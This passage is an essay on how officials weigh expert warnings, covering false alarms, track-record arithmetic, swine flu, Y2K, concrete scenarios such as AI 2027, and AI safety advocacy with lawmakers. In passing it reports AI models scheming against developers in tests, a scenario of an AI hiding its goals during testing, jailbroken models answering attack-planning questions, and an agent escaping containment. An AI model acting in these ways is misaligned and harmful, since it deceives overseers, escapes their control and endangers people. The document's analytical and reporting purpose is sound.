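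Officials also have their own views about whose evidence to trust. In a related experiment, Vivalt, Coville and Sampada KC asked people at such workshops to choose between programmes to increase school enrolment. Policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect was several percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. That difference is larger than the entire effect of most such programmes. The preference can be reasonable, since local experts may know things that foreign researchers do not, but it may also lead a minister to trust a familiar adviser over a much larger body of research.

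More evidence doesn't always help. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians tables comparing public and private providers of services such as schools. The politicians often misread the tables when the figures went against their political views. The researchers expected more evidence to correct this, but politicians who received more relied even more on their existing attitudes. Politicians, at least, seem to have much the same weakness that Campbell and Kay found in members of the public.

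## When the predicted harm does not come: false alarms and credibility

Officials who cannot judge an expert's argument can still check how the expert's earlier warnings turned out. But most of the unlikely disasters that experts warn about will not happen. How much this should count against an expert depends on why the disasters did not happen.

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam may burst this winter, and in spring it is still standing. The engineer may have misread the data and warned of a danger that didn't exist. Or the dam may have had a 5% chance of bursting and held, or the operator may have believed the warning and lowered the water level in time. People downstream see an intact dam in each case and will probably call the warning a false alarm, but only misreading the data would be a good reason to trust the engineer less.

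### What a quiet outcome shows

When a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%, a conscientious expert will warn about some harms that have just over a 1% chance of happening, and about 99 out of 100 of these will not happen. Warnings about likelier harms come true more often, so the expert's overall ratio of misses to hits will be lower than 99 to 1. Still, anyone who only counts misses and hits will think this expert is nearly always wrong.

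In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the villagers make this mistake. They see no wolf on the first two days, ignore the boy on the third, and get eaten. Two quiet days should hardly have changed their minds, since these would happen 90% of the time if the boy was right and 99% of the time if the true chance was ten times lower. (The story is a little unfair to the villagers, because three such warnings produce a wolf only 14% of the time.)

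We can learn more from a longer record of warnings, but less than people tend to assume. Suppose an expert warns about ten separate dangers and gives each a 5% chance, while a sceptic thinks the true chance is 0.5% each time. The probability that none of the ten harms occurs is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, if the expert is right, and 0.995¹⁰, or 0.95, if the sceptic is right. That outcome is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the sceptic is right. If none of the harms occurs, an official who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 61% chance of being right.

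| Warnings that came to nothing | Probability if the true chance is 5% | Probability if the true chance is 0.5% | Evidence for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.61 | 102 to 1 |

If one of the ten dangers had come true, it would have outweighed the nine that did not, and the record would favour the expert by 6.6 to 1. Warnings that state a higher probability are much easier to refute. If the expert had said 50% each time and none of the ten dangers had come true, the record would favour a colleague who said 5% by about 600 to 1.

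The calculation assumes that the ten dangers are separate. Someone who says every year for a decade that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 has repeated one forecast, so a decade without a catastrophe does not count as ten wrong forecasts.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that people should warn about serious harms while they are still improbable, and objects to denouncing anyone whose predicted harm doesn't occur. But an alarmist who is always wrong can also say after every false alarm that the chance was always small. Grace proposes collecting and scoring the predictions of each person or movement. Scoring requires a probability and a date, since nobody can score a warning that something "may" happen eventually.

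Scoring forecasters takes a long time, as the table shows, and few experts on distant technologies will give 50 separate warnings of disaster in a career. They could build a record faster by forecasting smaller and more common harms. A good score would show that the harms they call 5% likely generally happen about 5% of the time, but it would be weaker evidence about their forecast of a catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament suggested.

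### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Many experts fear blame for a false alarm, and may also fear that nobody will listen the next time. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the second concern with 354 psychology students who played managers of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

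Most of the students also received advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how likely frost had to be before the program recommended salt, and told some students the chance of frost. The results below come from LeClerc's (2014) dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in full. A compliance score of 1 means the advice made no difference to the students' choices, and a higher score means they followed it more.

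| Chance of frost at which the program recommended salt | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance with advice and a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even at its best setting, 20%, the program gave false alarms nearly two-thirds of the time. Raising the setting to 30% had no significant effect on students' trust, compliance or decisions. At 40%, the program missed most of the frosts, and students stopped following it. Telling students the probability of frost worked better. At the 20% setting, it lowered the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with a lowest possible cost of $920.

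The students gave less attention to the program with the most false alarms, but the effect was moderate. The researchers called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But the false-alarm rates differed by only 15 percentage points, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if 99% of warnings were false.

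Stating a low probability can also backfire. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with a similar task, students who read that the chance of frost was around 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth the cost. A warning of 1% or 5% might be even easier to dismiss. LeClerc suggests comparing the risk with its usual level. By one estimate, smokers have a 1.25% chance of getting lung cancer, which sounds small but is nearly six times the chance for non-smokers. Such comparisons can make people too cautious, though, and nobody knows the usual risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

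The field evidence comes mainly from tornadoes, since about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. The effect is large, but the researchers had no data on whether people took shelter.

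For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county and asked what people had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Yet they did not seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false.

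Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so, perhaps because people who watch for tornadoes also notice the false alarms. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to future warnings.

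Both surveys have weaknesses that could explain the conflict. Only 11% of the households in Trainor and colleagues' sample responded, and they came from 17 counties, so other differences between those counties might account for the result. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average county had a false-alarm rate of almost 90%, which made it hard to see what a lower rate would do. People may also say they will heed the next warning and then not heed it. The data on deaths avoid that problem, so there is probably some cry-wolf effect, but its size is very uncertain.

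Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more real events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have made this trade, and Simmons saw merit in it. His estimates with Sutter had suggested that trading one kind of error for the other would not reduce casualties.

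People's ideas of a false alarm also differ. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen as predicted, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group thought forecasters were lying. An expert who explains in advance that a harm will probably not happen may therefore lose less trust when it doesn't.

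It is hard to say how far these findings apply to a single distant risk. The students saw frost on 18 nights out of 60, and people in tornado country know that tornadoes are real. An official has never seen an AI catastrophe and so has no correct warnings to weigh against the false alarms, which could make the cry-wolf effect stronger. But officials hear such warnings less often than residents of Oklahoma hear about tornadoes, and they can ask the expert for reasons. Stating a probability should help officials too, because an expert who would act at 1% and an official who would act only at 10% can then disagree about the precaution without the official feeling misled. However, LeClerc and Joslyn tested this only with chances of frost between 8% and 51%.

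### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner describe two other reasons a major epidemic seemed likely. Every previous new strain had caused one, and according to one theory epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

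The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government spent about $124 million on the programme and probably another $100 million on the lawsuits that followed.

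The last major flu epidemic, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a similar loss, the $135 million programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%, or 11% at the final cost of $224 million. These sums ignore inflation and the deaths on both sides. The White House budget office was right to ask how likely the epidemic was. An expert who thought it had a 20% chance could defend the decision even after the epidemic failed to arrive.

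The case for vaccinating everyone at once was weaker. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, partly because the head of the government's disease agency thought distribution would take too long. He had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before massive outbreaks began. But in 1976 a stockpile would have avoided nearly all of the side effects. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers. Only four developed symptoms, all minor, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

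### The Y2K repairs

The Y2K fault is the usual example of a harm that people averted. To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned that systems at banks, power stations and government offices might fail when the date changed. Common estimates put the cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States. 1 January 2000 passed with little trouble, although some faults remained. One, in a Sheffield hospital computer, gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

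People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or wasted a fortune, and the quiet new year does little to settle it. Suppose someone had put the chance of serious disruption at 50% without repairs, and expected repairs to remove nine-tenths of that risk. The chance of a quiet new year was then 95% with the repairs, compared with 100% if there had never been any danger. A quiet new year was therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the doubters were right.

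The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending on Y2K repairs was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that made few repairs also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had already made for other customers. Programmers could also show that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what happened.

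The doubters are probably right that some of the spending was unnecessary, since many small firms could have waited for something to break and then fixed it. Their case is weaker for the large systems in which programmers found and corrected actual faults. Nobody could check the swine flu warning in this way, and most warnings about distant technologies can't be checked this way either.

### An audit of 88 alleged false alarms

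Single cases cannot show how often governments act on dangers that turn out not to exist. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first report on ignored warnings, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none that the editors considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

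| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution brought risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 swine flu, the US regulator's reluctance to approve food irradiation, and extra maize planted in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, and that governments far more often make the opposite mistake of failing to act on a real risk.

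The figure of four out of 88 depends heavily on the definitions. If half of the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 20 false positives. The rule about regulation also excludes the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, which was false and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulators, but a count of how often warnings are wrong should include it.

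*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the audit, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox thought its criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. This might explain why the researchers found so few false positives. The list of real risks does include some doubtful entries, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US food regulator considers generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

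The audit may also be too harsh in places. The absence of an epidemic does not prove there was no risk of one, so acting on swine flu may have been a reasonable gamble that turned out badly, not an error. The 88 cases also come mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so they are not a fair sample of warnings. The audit is good evidence that these critics often dismissed warnings as false alarms too soon, but officials cannot use it to estimate what share of new warnings will be wrong.

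### Trump's comparison of AI with climate change

Global warming was one of the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk. On 21 September 2026, President Donald Trump used global warming to dismiss warnings about AI. In a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote that the people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming" were now saying the same about AI. Arguing from a track record can be sound, but this argument works only if the same people made both predictions and the earlier one failed.

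Few of the people warning about AI also predicted that climate change would soon kill everyone. The AI warnings that month came largely from inside the industry. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for slower development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. These three are not known for such climate predictions, and neither are Hinton, Bengio and Coxon. Some public figures, such as Sanders and the UN's Guterres, have given strong warnings about both dangers. Their record might be a reason to discount their own warnings about AI, but it is not a reason to discount those of AI researchers.

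The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that limiting warming to about 1.5°C would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. This was a deadline for meeting a target, and the panel did not say that everyone would die if the world missed it. News reports described it as a twelve-year deadline to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in twelve years if people did not address climate change, though she later mocked those who took this literally.

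A few people did make predictions like the one Trump described. The retired ecologist Guy McPherson said there would be no humans left on Earth by 2026. He was wrong, but his view was far outside mainstream climate science. The twelve-year claim, even taken as literally as possible, cannot be proved wrong before 2030.

The rest of Trump's argument is also mistaken. He wrote that the planet was cooling and that "nobody was dead". Raw Story pointed out that NASA, under Trump's own administration, has said that the Earth is not cooling. It also cited a claim that climate change already kills millions of people a year. Estimates vary widely, but climate change does kill people. Brysse and colleagues found that climate scientists' formal projections have more often been too low than too high.

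The twelve-year figure shows how a fixed date can damage a warning. As people repeated it, they dropped the condition and spoke of the end of the world instead of a missed target. Opponents could then treat a statement about emissions as a failed prophecy. The same could happen with AI. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will still be here in 2036. Their survival would be only about 1.1 times as likely if there were no danger, so it would be weak evidence against the warning. Many people will nevertheless remember only the date, without the probability attached to it.

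Experts should deal with this by repeating the probability every time they give the date, and by saying whether the date is when they expect the harm or when it will be too late to prevent it. Never giving dates would also avoid the problem, but then nobody could check their warnings against what happened, and officials would not know how soon to act.

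## Concreteness: why particular dangers get attention and abstract ones do not

Details such as a date or a particular mechanism, event, victim or remedy can make a warning concrete. Politicians seem to respond more readily to such a warning than to a statement that a technology poses a catastrophic risk. But while some of these details help an official judge or reduce a danger, others only make it easier to picture.

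### Four ways to make a warning concrete

An engineer who thinks a dam is unsafe could tell a minister that water is seeping under the dam and washing away the soil that supports it. Other engineers can check this. The engineer could also describe a family who wake at night to find the river in their kitchen. The minister will probably remember the family, but will learn nothing from the story about whether the dam is likely to fail.

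A visit to the dam, where the minister can see muddy water coming out of the ground, is a demonstration, and a partial collapse that has already happened is an incident. Either gives the minister evidence beyond the engineer's word, though someone still has to explain what the mud means. Finally, the engineer can make a specific request, such as lowering the reservoir by three metres before winter. Officials can estimate the cost, and the minister can say yes or no.

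These details affect different parts of the decision. Evidence of a mechanism should change the official's estimate of how likely the harm is. A request lets the official estimate what a precaution would cost and how much of the loss it would prevent. A story should change none of these estimates, unless it reminds the official of a danger they had overlooked.

### The psychological evidence

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think in more general terms about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or connected with people unlike themselves. Someone going to a wedding next year may think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. This idea, called construal-level theory, could explain why distant dangers seem abstract. A catastrophe in 2050 would be distant in several of the ways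 the theory describes.

The usual test of the theory asks people to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of an everyday action. Locking a door, for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In 1998 Liberman and Trope found that people chose the abstract description much more often when they imagined acting next year than when they imagined acting tomorrow. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 2,941 people as part of a project involving 78 laboratories. People who imagined the distant future chose the abstract description for an average of 9.4 of 19 actions, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined the near future. The original effect was more than ten times as large. Separate experiments on physical distance and likelihood found no clear effect.

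*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply defending the theory, attributes the result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also reports a new study in which distance in time had an effect. Inattention probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because Calderon and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they excluded participants who failed a comprehension check. The effect may be real but small, and a difference of a third of one answer out of 19 does little to explain why governments neglect distant risks.

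The claim that people care more about an identifiable victim than about statistics has faced similar problems. For *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the story's appeal.

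FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which found no effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested a related claim, that people give more to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one. Their study of 2,003 Americans found no support for it either. Even if the effect exists, experts would find it hard to use in a warning about a future technology, because they would have to invent the victims.

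Vivid messages seem to persuade people slightly more than plain ones. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, mostly students. The vivid messages used pictures, personal stories or concrete words. On average, someone who saw a vivid message had a more favourable attitude afterwards than about 62% of those who saw the plain version, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the most extreme results, the figure falls to 57%. Small studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished, although the researchers thought this unlikely.

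Most of these messages were about health or products. Vividness influenced attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, as it is in any warning. Replacing abstract words or pictures with concrete ones changed people's intentions less than other kinds of vividness did, while personal testimony changed them more. These effects are too small to explain why some dangers get so much more political attention than others. If concreteness matters a great deal in politics, it is probably for reasons these experiments did not test, such as whether an official can act on the details.

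### More detail, less probability

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more likely to come true, but it can make it seem more probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their average answer was 0.47%, although this could not happen without the suspension that the first group had considered.

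The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none was inconsistent. Those who saw the shorter version may have failed to think of a reason for a suspension. If so, their estimate of 0.14% was too low, and the story was a useful reminder. Yudkowsky argues in *Burdensome Details* that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters, but adds that thinking of possible reasons for a suspension might also have helped them. An official who hears a detailed scenario can use it to think of ways the harm could happen, then estimate the chance of the harm from any cause.

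Many warnings about AI are stories with several steps. For example, a company builds a system far more capable than people, the system has goals that its makers did not intend, the system hides those goals during testing, the company gives it access to money and computers, and nobody stops it in time. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A listener who finds every step likely could easily conclude that the ending is likely too.

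Sceptics sometimes use this arithmetic to dismiss such warnings, but a scenario usually stands for many routes to the same harm. If there are four other independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the five leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.168) × 0.95⁴ ≈ 32%.

The routes may not be independent, though. If they all require the first two steps, their total probability cannot exceed 0.7², or 49%, however many routes there are. The sceptic's method is also easy to abuse, because anyone can divide an event into more steps. Ten steps with a 70% chance each give a total below 3%, but some of those steps may be almost certain once the earlier ones have happened.

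A concrete scenario can also lead officials to prepare for the wrong thing. In the example with five independent routes, a measure that blocked only the route in the story would reduce the risk from 32% to about 19%. A measure that worked half as well on every route might do just as much good but would be harder to explain with a story.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known scenario of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" in describing the development of AI from 2025 onwards. In their story, AI takes over the work of programmers and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which companies and countries race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. The scenario reached people who seldom read technical forecasts. In May 2025, a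 month after it came out, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times that he had read it.

The exact sequence of events in AI 2027 was almost certain not to happen, and Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as only one of many possible futures, but the title gave a year. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027 is 75%. If 2028 comes without AGI, readers who remember only the year in the title will think such a forecaster was wrong.

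The details also made the scenario easier to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantitative measures, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. Nobody could have run this kind of check on a warning that AI would soon become very powerful.

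The forecasters also revised their expected dates in public. The dates moved later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, gave earlier ones again. Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the scenario's models and found the story far-fetched. A year later, the company reported that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

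Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution, though anyone can check the predictions. More importantly, the grades cover only the beginning of the story, and accuracy about AI progress is weak evidence about catastrophe. A reader impressed by the early chapters could easily give the later ones too much credit.

### The Einstein letter and the MAUD report

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that officials respond more to numbers they can plan with than to a frightening description. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted mostly by Leo Szilard. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided only $6,000 for experiments.

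The MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, gave a much more specific account in July 1941. A year earlier Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb would need very little uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal. The committee confirmed that such a bomb was feasible and estimated what it would take to build one.

| Question | Einstein's letter, 1939 | MAUD report, 1941 |
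|---|---|---|
| How much uranium? | "A large mass" | About 25 pounds of uranium-235 |
| How destructive? | One bomb might destroy a port | Equal to about 1,800 tons of TNT |
| How could it reach a target? | By boat, as it might be too heavy for aircraft | By aircraft |
| What would it cost? | No estimate | About £5 million for a plant making three bombs a month |
| When could it be ready? | No date for a bomb | By the end of 1943 |

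Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. Many of the MAUD committee's figures were badly wrong. The Hiroshima bomb contained more than five times as much uranium as the committee had estimated, and the American project cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the estimate for the British plant. But the estimates had turned a vague possibility into a project that officials could compare with other uses of money and scientists.

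The two cases differed in more than concreteness. By late 1941 Germany had conquered much of Europe, the United States was close to entering the war, and Bush could speak to the president directly. Einstein had also asked for much less. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help raise money from private donors, so the small sum was not a complete rejection. The MAUD report was also not enough by itself. The head of the American uranium committee locked his copy in a safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to press the Americans to take it seriously.

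Roosevelt's decision also differed from most decisions about dangerous technologies because he wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, so he needed to know its cost and completion date. A government that wants to prevent a technology from doing harm needs to know other things, such as how much a restriction would reduce the risk and whether other countries would accept it. People who warn about AI have so far been more specific about when powerful systems will arrive than about either of these questions.

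### Grey goo

A vivid danger with little technical support has also drawn officials' attention. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves. If one machine copied itself every thousand seconds and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. People called this outcome "grey goo".

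The arithmetic is correct, since 36 doublings give about 68.7 billion. But it assumes that someone can build the first machine and that the copies never run out of energy or suitable material. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules, argued that machines could not pick up and place atoms in the way Drexler's idea seemed to require. Drexler replied that Smalley had misunderstood the proposal. The story gave a precise growth rate for a machine that nobody had come close to building and that might be impossible.

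The grey goo story still reached governments. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that called for a study of how to develop it responsibly, which was to cover self-replicating machines. That year newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later said he had never used the term. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It recommended more attention to the possible toxicity of very small manufactured particles, which companies were already using.

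The attention did some good, because it helped lead officials to a duller but more plausible danger. In 2004 Drexler himself argued that manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, and he regretted using the term "grey goo". By then, many scientists regarded the wider subject as science fiction.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has tried several ways of making the risk concrete for legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's early meetings with members of the UK's parliaments. About 80–85% of the members had only some familiarity with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One member of staff thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

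García Martínez recommends explaining how AI works before describing how it might escape control. Developers train an AI system on data instead of programming its abilities line by line, which the group sums up as "AI is grown, not built." The briefings then describe tests in which models schemed against their developers. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. The backflip is vivid, but it is little evidence of whether people will lose control of AI. Tests that show a model deceiving its developers are at least relevant to that question.

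The briefings also rely on famous names. A politician who is told that AI could cause extinction is likely to ask how, so the group starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. This may work well, but it appeals to authority and doesn't make the danger more specific.

In a later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A complaint about a local bus service gives a politician an obvious next step, but a warning about superintelligence does not. García Martínez now mentions possible actions earlier in the meeting. On the page about its American work, the group, ControlAI, calls for a global ban on developing superintelligence. The goal is clear, but one member of Congress cannot deliver it. In Britain,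 a supporter took a smaller step by proposing to amend a cybersecurity bill to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

Abstract language was less of an obstacle than people in Parliament predicted. Staff and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. About one in three of those briefed signed in the early meetings. Andrea (2026), also writing for ControlAI, later put the figure at about one in two. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but does not say what the rules should be, so signing it commits a politician to very little.

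These figures come from an advocate, and ControlAI uses them to attract donors. No comparison group of politicians heard a more abstract briefing, and those who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to the message than their colleagues. Politicians' influence on one another may also have mattered more than ControlAI's wording. García Martínez reports that support grew faster after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made signing seem less risky.

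### Demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives were able to question "jailbroken" AI models, which no longer refuse dangerous requests because someone has removed or bypassed their safeguards. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reported that the session was arranged by the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that works with the Department of Homeland Security. According to NCITE (2026), the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one of the models how someone could abduct a politician from Congress, and it replied within three seconds.

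Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that committee members felt a new urgency about regulating AI after a briefing in which they saw how the models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, was struck by how easy the tools were to obtain and thought Congress was "light years behind."

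The members could see for themselves that these models answer dangerous questions, but the session didn't show whether the answers would have worked or how much they added to what a determined attacker could find elsewhere. It also gave them almost no evidence about whether people might lose control of more advanced AI, because the models would have answered the same way whether or not that danger was real.

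House members at a roundtable six days earlier had shown a similar preference for dangers close at hand. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images, and AI that might refuse military orders. Rep. Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

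Different people can draw different lessons from the same demonstration. In May, Anthropic showed the Homeland Security Committee how its Mythos model found weaknesses in software, as described in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A committee aide told CyberScoop that this made it more urgent for federal agencies to get access to the best American models, to fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Someone more worried about losing control of AI might have concluded that nobody should build such models yet. Even when a demonstration establishes what a system does, officials still need an argument about what to do next.

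### What focusing events produce

On Tuesday 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face. By Thursday, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) had reported two new bills. One, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy. In the other, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models.

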